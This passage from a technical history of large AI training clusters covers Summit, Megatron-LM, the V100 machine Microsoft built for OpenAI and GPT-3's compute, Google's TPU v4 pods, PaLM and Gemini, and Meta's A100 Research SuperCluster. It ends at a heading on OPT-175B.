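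The method was the same as in the ImageNet races, but the machine now had to add up corrections from 27,360 GPUs after every step. Each GPU's corrections came to only about 50 megabytes, according to ASCAC's *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (2018), slides for a committee that advises the Department of Energy. The slides list data supply as another difficulty, because the training set took up 20 terabytes and the GPUs went through it quickly.

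Summit's shared file system was too slow for this kind of work. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019), which describes another Summit project, gives the file system's speed as 2.5 terabytes a second, while 27,600 GPUs that each read half a gigabyte a second need almost 14. Each node also had a solid-state drive that could read 6 gigabytes a second, or about 28 terabytes a second across the machine. The project solved the problem by copying the data to these drives before the run.

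Kurth and colleagues reached 326 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. They sustained 999 PFLOP/s in 16-bit and briefly reached 1,130. The 27,360 GPUs had a combined 16-bit peak of 3,420 PFLOP/s, so sustained utilisation was 29%.

The network trained this way was less accurate than one trained on fewer GPUs. In slides from NERSC, a Department of Energy computing center, accuracy is the area where the network's answer and the label overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. The best result was about 73%, but accuracy fell to about 55% with batches of more than 1,500 images. A run on 27,360 GPUs needs a batch of at least 27,360 images to give each GPU one. Facebook had encountered the same large-batch problem with 256 GPUs, and according to the slides it was still unsolved at this scale. The run did show that Summit could keep nearly all its GPUs busy training one network.

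Kurth and colleagues also trained a different network on 5,300 P100s in Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, at 21 PFLOP/s. Piz Daint therefore had more than five times as many P100s as Nvidia's first SaturnV.

*Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019) describes a project that used even more of Summit, 27,510 GPUs. But its software searches for good network designs, and each GPU apparently tested different candidates, as in Zoph and Le's experiment at Google. That work is much easier to spread over a large machine.

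### Nvidia's SuperPOD and Megatron-LM

The clusters companies described in 2019 were far smaller than Summit. Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD had 92 servers with 16 V100s each, 1,472 in total, and a 16-bit peak of 184 PFLOP/s, about a nineteenth of Summit's. The SuperPOD was also smaller than the 5,280-GPU SaturnV that Nvidia had announced in 2017, but the SuperPOD certainly ran. According to CRN's *Nvidia Sets New Conversational AI Records, Shares Code To Help Others*, Nvidia used all 1,472 GPUs to train BERT-Large, a language model designed at Google, in minutes. A single server took 2.8 days.

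*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes how Nvidia then trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 24 times as many as BERT-Large, on 512 of the SuperPOD's GPUs. The largest model the researchers ran on a single V100 had 1.2 billion parameters, so they split each copy of the larger model across eight GPUs and trained 64 copies in parallel.

Their contribution was a way to split individual matrix multiplications without much communication. In one part of each layer, the software multiplies the input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Suppose that two GPUs share this work. Cutting A into an upper half A₁ and a lower half A₂ leaves each GPU with only part of every sum. The GPUs must then add up their results before they can apply GeLU, because

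GeLU(X₁A₁ + X₂A₂) ≠ GeLU(X₁A₁) + GeLU(X₂A₂)

Cutting A into a left half and a right half avoids the wait. Each GPU computes complete numbers for its own columns and can apply GeLU to them immediately:

Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) on the first GPU, Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂) on the second

If the second matrix is split to match, into an upper half B₁ and a lower half B₂, each GPU can multiply its Y by its own half of B. The GPUs then add their results in a single exchange to get the answer, Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. Shoeybi and colleagues split the other main part of each layer, called attention, similarly. Each layer then needs two exchanges when the model makes its predictions and two more when the software computes corrections. The GPUs have to wait for each exchange, so it helps to keep all eight in one server, where the links are fastest.

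The 512 GPUs sustained 15.1 PFLOP/s, or 29.5 TFLOP/s each. A single GPU training the 1.2-billion-parameter model sustained 39 TFLOP/s, so coordination reduced the speed of each GPU by about a quarter.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make the prediction, and the other four compute the corrections. Shoeybi and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or 157 billion tokens. The whole run therefore required about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take at least six days at 15.1 PFLOP/s.

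Microsoft used even fewer chips to train Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was the largest published language model when it appeared in early 2020. The training ran on 16 servers with 16 V100s each, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*. Those 256 GPUs were less than 1% of Summit's total.

In December 2019 Google trained a smaller model, the 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot Meena, on 1,024 TPU v3s for 30 days. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written mostly at Google, puts the training compute at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, about 14 times the estimate for Nvidia's model.

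### The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI

In May 2020, at its Build conference, Microsoft announced a supercomputer in its Azure cloud for OpenAI's exclusive use. The company described it as a single system with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 processor cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. That is 50 gigabytes per second, about twice the network bandwidth of a Summit node.

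Microsoft did not disclose the machine's GPU model, location or benchmark speed. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson declined to give the speed or chip types when asked, and that OpenAI had nothing to add. The Register later added, citing industry sources, that the GPUs were V100s and the processors were AMD's second-generation Epyc chips, code-named Rome.

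The number of CPU cores is high for a machine with 10,000 GPUs. If each server had eight GPUs, a common design, there would be 1,250 servers, and each would need 228 cores. But a server with two of the largest Rome chips, at 64 cores each, has only 128. Either the servers had fewer GPUs or, more likely, the system also included many servers without GPUs. OpenAI had a use for such servers, since it had rented 128,000 cores just to run the video game for OpenAI Five.

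Later that month OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). In it, OpenAI confirmed that it had trained all its GPT-3 models on V100 GPUs, on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but did not identify the cluster.

At Microsoft's Build conference in 2024, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that Microsoft had built the machine in 2019 and that OpenAI had used it to train GPT-3. Bisson, a journalist who covered the talk, reported that it had 10,000 V100s. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also linked the machine to GPT-3 at the conference when he compared it with the two larger ones that followed, but he dated it to 2020. Both dates could be right if Microsoft installed the GPUs in stages. Much of the machine must have been running by early 2020 for OpenAI to finish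 GPT-3 and publish the results in May.

These statements make GPT-3 a case of confirmed use, but they do not settle how many of the GPUs OpenAI used.

### The "top five" claim

Microsoft said in 2020 that the machine would rank among the top five in the Top500, but it never appeared on the list. Russinovich said in a 2024 talk that it would have placed in the top five if Microsoft had submitted a result. Bisson, reporting on the talk, nevertheless wrote that it took fifth place in the world rankings.

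The claim is believable. The machine in fifth place at the time was Frontera, at the University of Texas, with a 64-bit peak of 38 PFLOP/s. Tianhe-2A, the upgraded Tianhe-2, was fourth with 100, according to The Register. A V100 has a 64-bit peak of about 7 TFLOP/s, so 10,000 of them have about 70 PFLOP/s, between the two. This leaves out the CPUs, which add little in a machine of this kind. In Sierra, the GPUs provided over 96% of the total, according to TOP500's *With Sierra, NNSA Embraces Heterogeneous Supercomputing*.

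The ranking depends on measured Linpack speed, however, which is always lower than the peak. Summit, which used V100s, scored 122 PFLOP/s in June 2018 and later 148.6, the figure in *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025). Those scores equal 4.4 and 5.4 TFLOP/s per GPU. At the same rates, 10,000 V100s would score between 44 and 54 PFLOP/s, more than Frontera's theoretical peak. The claim soon went out of date, because Japan's Fugaku entered the list in first place in June 2020, which would have moved a fifth-place machine down to sixth.

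For AI, fifth place undersells the machine. Of the top five supercomputers in May 2020, only Summit and Sierra relied on GPUs, so by 16-bit peak the OpenAI machine would have come third. The table compares it with four other V100 machines:

| Cluster | Owner | V100s | 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | Largest known training job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 27,648 | 3,456 | one climate network on 27,360 GPUs |
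| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 17,280 | 2,160 | none published |
| OpenAI's machine in Azure | Microsoft | 10,000 | 1,250 | GPT-3, on an unknown share of the GPUs |
| SaturnV, upgraded | Nvidia | 5,280 | 660 | none known; unclear when Nvidia finished it |
| DGX SuperPOD | Nvidia | 1,472 | 184 | BERT-Large on all 1,472 GPUs |

The OpenAI machine's peak performance was almost twice what Nvidia had planned for SaturnV and ten times that of a TPU v3 pod, a large increase over earlier machines that companies had built for AI.

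### How long GPT-3 took

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23. If all 10,000 V100s had worked on it at 30% utilisation, the run would have lasted

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (10,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 840,000 seconds, or 9.7 days

The real utilisation was lower. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 had averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s on GPT-3, just under 20% of its peak. At that speed, the run takes 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. Each of its about 94,000 steps processes 3.2 million tokens and takes 13.6 seconds.

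Low utilisation was normal for V100s, and Google's TPUs did better:

| Training run | Accelerators | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate network | 27,360 V100s | 36.5 | 29% |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 V100s | 29.5 | 23% |
| Meena | 1,024 TPU v3s | 42.3 | 34% |
| GPT-3 | up to 10,000 V100s | 24.6 | 20% |

The share for Megatron-LM is based on a peak of 130 TFLOP/s, because the V100s in Nvidia's servers ran slightly faster than usual. An outsider who assumed the common figure of 40% for GPT-3 would estimate a run half as long, or a cluster half as large, as the measured speed implies.

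The 14.8-day figure assumes that GPT-3 trained on 10,000 GPUs. Patterson and colleagues say in an appendix that they took this number from Nvidia. Their source appears to be NVIDIA's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, which quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 trained on part of a cluster and, a few lines later, Microsoft's description of the 10,000-GPU machine. Nvidia never wrote that GPT-3 had used all of it. The number of GPUs hardly affects Patterson and colleagues' energy estimate, because 1,000 GPUs running for ten times as long would use about the same energy. But others have since repeated the number as fact. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, says GPT-3 trained on 10,000 V100s and cites OpenAI's paper, which says only that part of a cluster was used.

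What the measured speed does establish is the total amount of work, about 148,000 GPU-days. The length of the run depends on how many GPUs shared it:

| V100s | Days at 24.6 TFLOP/s each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 148 |

OpenAI did not have time to train GPT-3 on a much smaller share of the cluster. Patterson and colleagues date the run to 2020, and OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May, so training took at most 148 days. OpenAI needed at least 1,000 GPUs to finish in that time, and probably many more, because it also had to test the finished model on more than two dozen sets of tasks before publishing. If the run began in late 2019, the minimum would be somewhat lower.

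The machine's power requirement is also uncertain. OpenAI measured 330 watts per V100 and reported a PUE of 1.10, which comes to 3.6 MW for 10,000 GPUs. Applying Pilz and colleagues' method to the chip's maximum of 300 watts gives 6.7 MW. The lower figure is probably too low for the whole machine, since Summit needed 470 watts per GPU and OpenAI's machine also had many CPU cores to power. Patterson and colleagues put the energy for training GPT-3 at 1,287 megawatt-hours. They used the US grid average to estimate the carbon emissions because they had no figure for the site's own electricity supply.

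In theory, Summit could have trained GPT-3 two years earlier. At the speed per GPU that OpenAI achieved, training would have taken a little over five days on all of Summit, or 18 consecutive runs of the largest job allowed in Sierra's main queue. Both machines would probably have been slower than this, because their V100s had 16 gigabytes of memory each, half as much as the ones Nvidia used for Megatron-LM, so each copy of the model would have had to be spread over more GPUs.

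## 2020 to 2023: Google's TPU v4 pods and training across several of them

In 2020 Google began to install pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 275 TFLOP/s, which gives a pod a peak of 1,126 PFLOP/s, or 1.1 EFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s). That is nine times the peak of a TPU v3 pod and 90% of the peak of the 10,000-GPU machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI. Google had dozens of these pods by 2023, according to the main public account of the design, by Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues at Google.

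Google was slow to talk about its TPU v4 pods. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils fourth generation TPU AI chip* reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the TPU v4 in May 2021 and said that many pods were already running. In *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems*, published in October 2022, The Next Platform was still guessing when production had started, and its guess was late 2021.

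### How mirrors wire a pod

The chips of a TPU v3 pod form a flat grid with fixed cables. In a TPU v4 pod the grid has three dimensions, and each chip has six links of 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. When all the chips work as one 16 × 16 × 16 torus, a cut through the middle crosses 256 rings twice each, so the bisection bandwidth is

2 × 16 × 16 × 50 = 25,600 gigabytes a second

A two-dimensional torus of 64 × 64 chips with the same links could send 2 × 64 × 50 = 6,400 GB/s from one half of the pod to the other. The third dimension quadruples that rate.

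Google builds the pod from cubic blocks of 64 chips, four along each edge. Each block fills one rack, together with the 16 host computers that supply its chips with data. Copper cables connect the chips within a block. Another 96 links, 16 from each of the block's six faces, run over optical fiber to a set of 48 optical switches. Each switch receives two fibers from every block, from matching positions on opposite faces. A pod has 64 blocks, so 128 fibers run to each switch and 6,144 to all 48.

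Inside the switch, tiny mirrors tilt to reflect the light from one fiber into another. The connection stays in place until the mirrors move again. An ordinary network switch processes every packet of data, while an optical switch only reflects light, so it needs little power and causes no congestion.

Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, describe what happens when someone at Google starts a job. Suppose a researcher asks for 512 chips in an 8 × 8 × 8 cube:

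1. Borg, Google's scheduling software, picks eight free blocks. They can be anywhere in the pod.
2. A program called the Pod Manager gives each block a position in the cube and works out which faces have to meet.
3. The Pod Manager sends instructions to the switches. Each of the 48 connects eight pairs of fibers, so the cube needs 384 connections, minus any that are already in place.
4. Each host computer runs a short hardware test. If one fails, Borg starts again with other blocks.
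5. Another program sets the routes that data will take between chips, and training begins.

If a host computer breaks down during training, Borg stops the job and finds a replacement block. The mirrors move to connect the replacement, and the job resumes from its last saved copy. *Gemini* (2023), the report by Google's Gemini Team on the models of that name, gives the time for rearranging the blocks as around 10 seconds.

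The researcher can also choose the shape in which the chips are connected, which affects training speed. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues describe a language model on 512 chips that a novice user had set up as 4 × 8 × 16. Changing the shape to 8 × 8 × 8 and dividing the model differently between the chips made training 2.3 times faster. A similar search for a better setup made an expert's GPT-3 configuration 20% faster.

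### Why 4,096 chips need them

Google turned to optical switches mainly because something in a machine this large is usually broken. A pod has 1,024 host computers, and Google designed for each to be unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time. A training job needs all of its chips at every step. If a fixed grid of 4,096 chips had to be complete before it could run, and hosts failed independently, the chance of finding it complete would be the availability of one host raised to the power of 1,024:

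| Availability of each host | Chance that all 1,024 work | Average number of complete blocks, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 36% | 63.0 |
| 99.5% | 0.6% | 59.1 |
| 99.0% | 0.003% | 54.5 |

With the switches, a failed host removes only its own block. Even in the bottom row, a job that needs 48 blocks, or 3,072 chips, can nearly always run, but one that needs all 64 can't. Zu and colleagues measured the same pattern in working pods, where availability stayed high up to about 50 blocks and then fell.

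Google's use of the pods reflects this limit. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues sampled the slices (the parts of a pod that Google assigns to single jobs) in use on one day in November 2022. About 29% were smaller than a block, 6% had 3,072 chips, and no larger size reached 0.1%. Full-pod jobs were rare, but Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU v4 records fastest training times on five MLPerf 2.0 benchmarks* describes two benchmark runs on all 4,096 chips.

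Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of the host machines and 0.04% of the switches in an average pod fail each day, or about four machines every five days and one switch every seven weeks. A broken switch is harder to deal with because each switch carries links from every block. Google's software can route data around the missing links, but this slowed the jobs that Zu and colleagues tested by 0.5% to 8.6%.

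The switches and fibers account for less than 5% of a pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues estimate that a version with InfiniBand, the usual network for GPU clusters, would need 568 switches instead of 48. Adding up corrections would take about twice as long in that version, but communication is only part of training, so the total slowdown might be as little as 10%. They think it would matter more that Google could not work around failures as it does now. Google would also be unable to use each rack as soon as it was ready.

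### Eight pods in Oklahoma

In May 2022 Google announced a group of TPU v4 pods for its cloud customers at its data center in Mayes County, Oklahoma. The Next Platform's *Google Stands Up Exascale TPUv4 Pods On The Cloud* quotes Pichai as saying that it had eight pods and nearly 9 exaflops in total. The arithmetic agrees:

8 × 4,096 = 32,768 chips

32,768 × 275 TFLOP/s = 9.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 9.0 EFLOP/s

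This is 2.6 times the 16-bit peak of Summit and seven times that of OpenAI's V100 machine. In *Google Cloud unveils world’s largest publicly available ML hub*, Gupta and Sapozhnikov (2022) wrote that they believed the hub was the largest open to the public by total computing power, a narrower claim than "largest cluster".

Reports differ on how much of Google's Oklahoma hub was running in 2022. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Google launches TPU v4 chips, builds 9 exaflops AI cluster* that Google was installing the eight pods, while insideHPC reported in *Google Cloud Says TPU-Powered Machine Learning Hub Delivers 9 Exaflops Aggregate Power* (2022) that Google already operated them. At least part of the hub was working by the end of June, when the MLPerf 2.0 benchmark results came out. Google set five records and made four of the runs in Oklahoma. Two of its entries used full pods, so at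 least one complete pod was probably working there. In October, The Next Platform described all eight pods as in place.

The eight pods count as eight clusters if dedicated links must connect all the chips in a cluster, or as one if the slower, general-purpose data center network between host computers is enough. Each pod's 48 switches connect only its own 64 blocks. A chip can write directly to the memory of any other chip in its pod, but data for another pod has to travel over the data center network.

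Customers, too, had to use the hub as a set of separate machines, and could not have trained one model on all of it in 2022. Google said in an August 2023 announcement, which TechPowerUp reproduced, that TPU jobs had until then been limited to one slice, with a maximum of 3,072 chips for TPU v4.

Google itself did not have this restriction, and its engineers use "cluster" for the larger unit. Jouppi and Swing wrote on a 2023 slide that a single cluster held up to eight pods. All eight pods in Oklahoma were also at one data center, so they count as a single site. By that definition, the hub was one cluster with 32,768 chips and a peak of 9.0 EFLOP/s. But there is no public record of a training run that used all of it, and the hub's peak is little indication of the size of any one customer's largest job.

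### PaLM

The best-documented run to span TPU v4 pods produced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google presented in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that it trained on 6,144 chips in two pods, more TPUs than Google had ever used for one training run. An even split would put 3,072 chips in each pod, exactly the 48 blocks that a pod can reliably supply. Narang and Chowdhery compare PaLM with two other large runs:

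| Model | Developer | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | up to 4,096 TPU v3s, several pods | 504 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2,240 A100s | 699 |
| PaLM | Google | 6,144 TPU v4s, two pods | 1,690 |

PaLM's training text came to 780 billion tokens, according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was

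6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

or eight times that of GPT-3.

Narang and Chowdhery give a utilisation of 57.8%, a record for a language model of this size. This is *hardware* utilisation, which includes work that the chips do twice, so it is the wrong figure for the training compute formula. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after making a prediction and recomputes them when it needs them for the corrections. Repeating the whole prediction raises the six operations per parameter to eight. If PaLM's chips had repeated all of it, their useful utilisation would have been 57.8% × 6/8, or 43%. The true value while the job was running therefore lies between 43% and 57.8%.

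Average utilization over the whole run was lower still. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues report that the run lasted 50 days, while Jouppi and Swing report 56. At peak speed, 6,144 chips would do 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 50 days and 8.2 × 10^24 in 56, so the useful work was 35% or 31% of the maximum. Restarts and periods when the job had fewer chips may explain part of the gap. Estimating the training compute from the 57.8% figure and a 50-day run would give a result two thirds too high, while using the standard guess of 40% would give one only about 15% too high.

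### Moving data between pods

Google trained PaLM on two pods using a new system called Pathways. Programs in JAX, one of Google's main tools for writing neural networks, ordinarily could not use more than one pod because they could exchange data only over the pod's own links. Pathways also sent data between pods over the data center network (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, *Pathways*, 2022).

Google sent as little data as possible over the slow network between the pods. Splitting a model between chips, as Nvidia's Megatron-LM does, requires the chips to exchange data in every layer, so Google split the model this way only within each pod. Each of the two pods held a complete copy of PaLM, so they had to exchange corrections only once per step. The chips in each pod first added up their corrections over the fast links, and the host computers then swapped the totals with the other pod.

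Barham and colleagues tested this arrangement on a smaller scale, with a 136-billion-parameter model on two groups of 1,024 TPU cores. The groups had to exchange 1,030 gigabytes per step, yet training ran at about 97% of the speed of a single group of 2,048 cores. At the same ratio of data exchanged to parameters, PaLM would have needed to move about 4,000 gigabytes between its pods per step.

Because the loss was only 3%, Google could add pods to a job instead of building a bigger pod. Jouppi and Swing show a scheduling chart of six pods at one moment of the PaLM run. Other jobs were running alongside PaLM, so it evidently used only part of the cluster.

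### Gemini Ultra, across data centers

Google went beyond a single data center to train Gemini Ultra, the largest of the Gemini 1.0 models it announced in December 2023. *Gemini* states that the training used "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators" across multiple data centers. As with PaLM, each pod, which the Gemini Team calls a SuperPod, split the model among its own chips, and the pods exchanged corrections over Google's networks. All the pods stayed in step, rather than training separately and merging their results now and then.

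"Multiple data centers" probably means separate sites, though it could mean several buildings on one campus. The Gemini Team distinguishes the network within a cluster from the one between clusters, and its references for these networks include a 2018 paper on the wide-area network that connects Google's data centers around the world.

Failures mattered even more at this scale. The usual remedy is to save a copy of the model to storage regularly and reload it after a breakdown, which wastes the work done since the last copy and the time spent reloading. For Gemini, Google kept spare copies in the memory of other chips, so a pod that lost its state could recover it from an intact copy. The share of time that the largest job spent on useful new steps rose from 85% to 97%, which alone meant 14% more training from the same chips.

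Occasionally a defective chip produces a wrong number without stopping, and the Gemini Team expected this to affect training every week or two. To find such chips, Google repeated parts of the calculation exactly and looked for differences. It also held back a few blocks in each pod as replacements, so not every chip was training at once.

The Gemini Team did not publish the number of chips or the length of the run. It described the scale only as a significant increase over PaLM 2, PaLM's successor. The public evidence confirms the type of chip and the use of several data centers, but not whether Gemini Ultra was trained on 10,000 chips or 50,000.

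### The job on 50,944 chips

A month before the Gemini announcement, *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) described a job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips. The v5e is cheaper and slower than the v4, with a 16-bit peak of 197 TFLOP/s. Its pods have only 256 chips each, connected in a 16 × 16 two-dimensional torus, according to *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small language models. The job joined 199 of these pods, for a total peak of 10.0 EFLOP/s, equal to about 10,100 H100s. Together they had 55% more chips than the v4 pods in Oklahoma but only 11% more computing speed.

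The job used Multislice, the software that first let Google's cloud customers train across pods. As with PaLM, each pod held a copy of the model, but there were now 199 pods. The links inside the pods could carry 73,400 terabits a second in total, 58 times the 1,270 that the network between pods could carry. Storage could supply only 1 terabit a second, which would hardly matter with two pods. But if all 199 pods loaded a saved copy of a 128-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 1.5 terabytes, starting the job would take 40 minutes. Google's engineers changed the software so that one pod loads the copy and sends it to the rest, which by their calculation takes 16 seconds.

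Google timed the training of models with 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion parameters, mostly on 1 to 160 pods. On all 199 pods, training ran at 5.32 × 10^18 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about 27% of the cluster's 8-bit peak. At that speed, the cluster would take five and a half days to do as much arithmetic as went into PaLM.

But this was a speed test, and it didn't produce a leading model. Anantharaman reports operations per second and start-up times, but not how good the models were or how long they trained. The largest model tested had less than a quarter of PaLM's parameters. Speed alone also doesn't show that 199 copies could have trained a model well, since the batch grows with the number of copies and very large batches can harm accuracy. Google's claim covered only the number of chips in publicly disclosed jobs, so it excluded any that Google or its competitors had kept secret.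 For comparison, the larger of the first Gemma models, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4,096 v5e chips in 16 pods, 8% as many chips as the speed test used.

The location of the 199 pods is unknown. They communicated over Jupiter, Google's network within data centers, which suggests a single site. SiliconANGLE (2024) called the 50,000 chips a single cluster, but in the sense used by Kubernetes, a program for managing groups of computers. A Kubernetes cluster is a set of machines under common control, which need not share a campus.

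### Two different records

From 2022 on, then, Google's largest training run and its largest cluster were separate quantities:

| Run or cluster | Chips | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 1.7 | trained in two pods |
| Oklahoma hub, May 2022 | 32,768 TPU v4s | 9.0 | eight pods at one site; no run on all of them |
| Speed test, November 2023 | 50,944 TPU v5es | 10.0 | 199 pods; site not named |
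| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | unknown number of TPU v4s | unknown | trained across several data centers |

PaLM was trained on less than a fifth as many chips as Google had in Oklahoma, so its chip count understates the size of that site. Gemini Ultra was trained across more than one site, so its chip count could overstate the size of any one of them, although it may have used fewer chips than the Oklahoma hub alone contained. The number of chips in a run can be estimated from the model's training compute, but for Google after 2022 that number no longer sets even a minimum for the size of any one site.

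The largest single site is still worth recording, and for TPU v4 the best candidate is the Oklahoma hub. Google publishes little about its TPUs, so it may have had larger groups of pods for its own use. But if one cluster held at most eight pods in August 2023, as Jouppi and Swing's slide indicates, a larger TPU v4 site would have needed at least two clusters on the same campus.

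## 2020 to 2023: A100 clusters at Meta and elsewhere

Google trained its largest models on its own chips, but most other companies bought theirs from Nvidia, whose leading chip from 2020 was the A100. By 2023 the A100 was the most common chip in the large clusters that Pilz and colleagues tracked. The best-documented A100 cluster is Meta's Research SuperCluster (Meta was called Facebook until 2021). It had 6,080 GPUs in January 2022 and 16,000 by May 2023. But Meta trained its best-known language models of those years on about 1,000 or 2,000 GPUs at a time, and rented the GPUs for one of them from Microsoft.

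### What the A100 changed

An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, two and a half times that of a V100. A typical server still had eight GPUs, but its network bandwidth grew even more than its computing speed. In the server that Microsoft designed for its Azure cloud, each of the eight A100s has its own InfiniBand link of 200 gigabits per second. Together the links carry 1.6 terabits per second, four times the bandwidth of each GPU server in the V100 machine that Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

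Customers could rent from one to hundreds of these servers. Microsoft expected most programs to run two to three times as fast as on V100s without changes, about the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. Its claim of "up to 20x" depended on special features such as sparsity.

The A100 also had more memory, at 40 and later 80 gigabytes, compared with 16 or 32 for the V100. A single server with eight of the 80-gigabyte A100s had 640 gigabytes, enough to hold GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of parameters, though not everything else needed to train it.

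The faster links made it practical to store a model in small pieces across the whole cluster. Meta did this for OPT-175B, a language model as large as GPT-3. Each server keeps a slice of the parameters, fetches the rest from other servers when it needs them, and then discards them. Suppose that a server fetches all the parameters twice per step, once for the predictions and once for the corrections, and then exchanges corrections of the same size. The traffic takes

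3 × 350 GB ÷ 200 GB/s ≈ 5 seconds

The arithmetic for one step of OPT-175B took about 19 seconds, at eight operations per parameter including recomputation, so most of the traffic could overlap with it. At the older servers' 50 gigabytes per second, the traffic would have taken 21 seconds, and the GPUs would have had to wait.

### Meta's Research SuperCluster

Meta decided in early 2020 to design a new research cluster from scratch, and announced it on January 24, 2022, in *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster*. Researchers were already using the cluster, which had 760 Nvidia DGX A100 servers, or 6,080 GPUs. Meta planned to reach 16,000 GPUs by mid-2022. According to CRN's *Facebook Parent Meta Taps Nvidia GPUs For ‘Fastest AI Supercomputer’*, Nvidia said this would be the largest DGX A100 installation at any customer.

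On May 18, 2023, Meta (2023) announced that it had completed the expansion to 2,000 servers and 16,000 GPUs. It did not say when it had installed the last GPUs, so May 2023 is the latest possible completion date. Later accounts do not clearly separate the planned cluster from the finished one. Meta (2024), introducing the company's H100 clusters, said it had first shared details of the SuperCluster, "featuring 16,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs", in 2022, when 9,920 of those GPUs had yet to be added.

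The peak of the finished cluster was

16,000 × 312 TFLOP/s = 4.99 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 5.0 EFLOP/s

which matches the "nearly 5 exaflops" in both of Meta's announcements and confirms that Meta did not count sparsity. In January 2022 Meta believed that this would make it the fastest AI supercomputer in the world. Four months later Google announced its 9.0-EFLOP/s hub in Oklahoma, and by 2023 Meta was calling its own machine "one of the fastest". In 64-bit arithmetic, Peckham (2022), in *Facebook Parent Meta’s New AI Supercomputer Will Be ‘World’s Fastest’*, estimated a Linpack speed of over 220 PFLOP/s, about half that of Fugaku.

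Meta also disclosed in the 2022 announcement that its previous research cluster, designed in 2017, had 22,000 V100s and ran 35,000 training jobs a day. Its 16-bit peak was about 2.75 EFLOP/s, more than twice that of OpenAI's V100 machine and higher than Sierra's. Meta did not say when the cluster reached 22,000 GPUs. If the cluster had grown to that size by 2020, it was larger than OpenAI's machine from the start, and OpenAI's was only the largest AI cluster that a company had disclosed.

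The old cluster had a higher peak than the first phase of the new one, which reached 1.9 EFLOP/s. But large language models trained three times as fast on the new cluster, cutting a nine-week job to three weeks. Each job used only part of either cluster, and its speed depended more on the chips and links it used than on the cluster's total size.

#### Network and storage

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describe the network. Twenty servers form a group, and GPUs in the same position in their servers share a switch. The first GPUs of all twenty servers can therefore exchange data through one switch, as can the second GPUs, and so on. Traffic between groups passes through a second layer of switches. According to Meta, this layer had enough capacity for every GPU to use its full link at once. (The 2023 announcement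 gives the network's speed as 16 terabits per second. This is probably a misplaced decimal point, since the other sources give 1,600 gigabits, or 1.6 terabits, for each server.)

Meta planned one exabyte (a million terabytes) of storage that could supply training data at 16 terabytes per second. By May 2023 the storage had reached that speed, with a little over half the planned capacity. Each of the 16,000 GPUs could then read about a gigabyte per second, compared with some 90 megabytes per second per GPU from Summit's shared file system. Meta built so much storage partly because it wanted to train on images, video and text from its own platforms. The cluster had no direct connection to the internet, and its software decrypted this data only just before training.

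Kokolis and colleagues also describe a sister cluster of 8,000 A100s, used mainly for computer vision. Meta has not published the location of either cluster. If both are on the same campus, the site had 24,000 A100s and a peak of 7.5 EFLOP/s, which is still less than Google's hub.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

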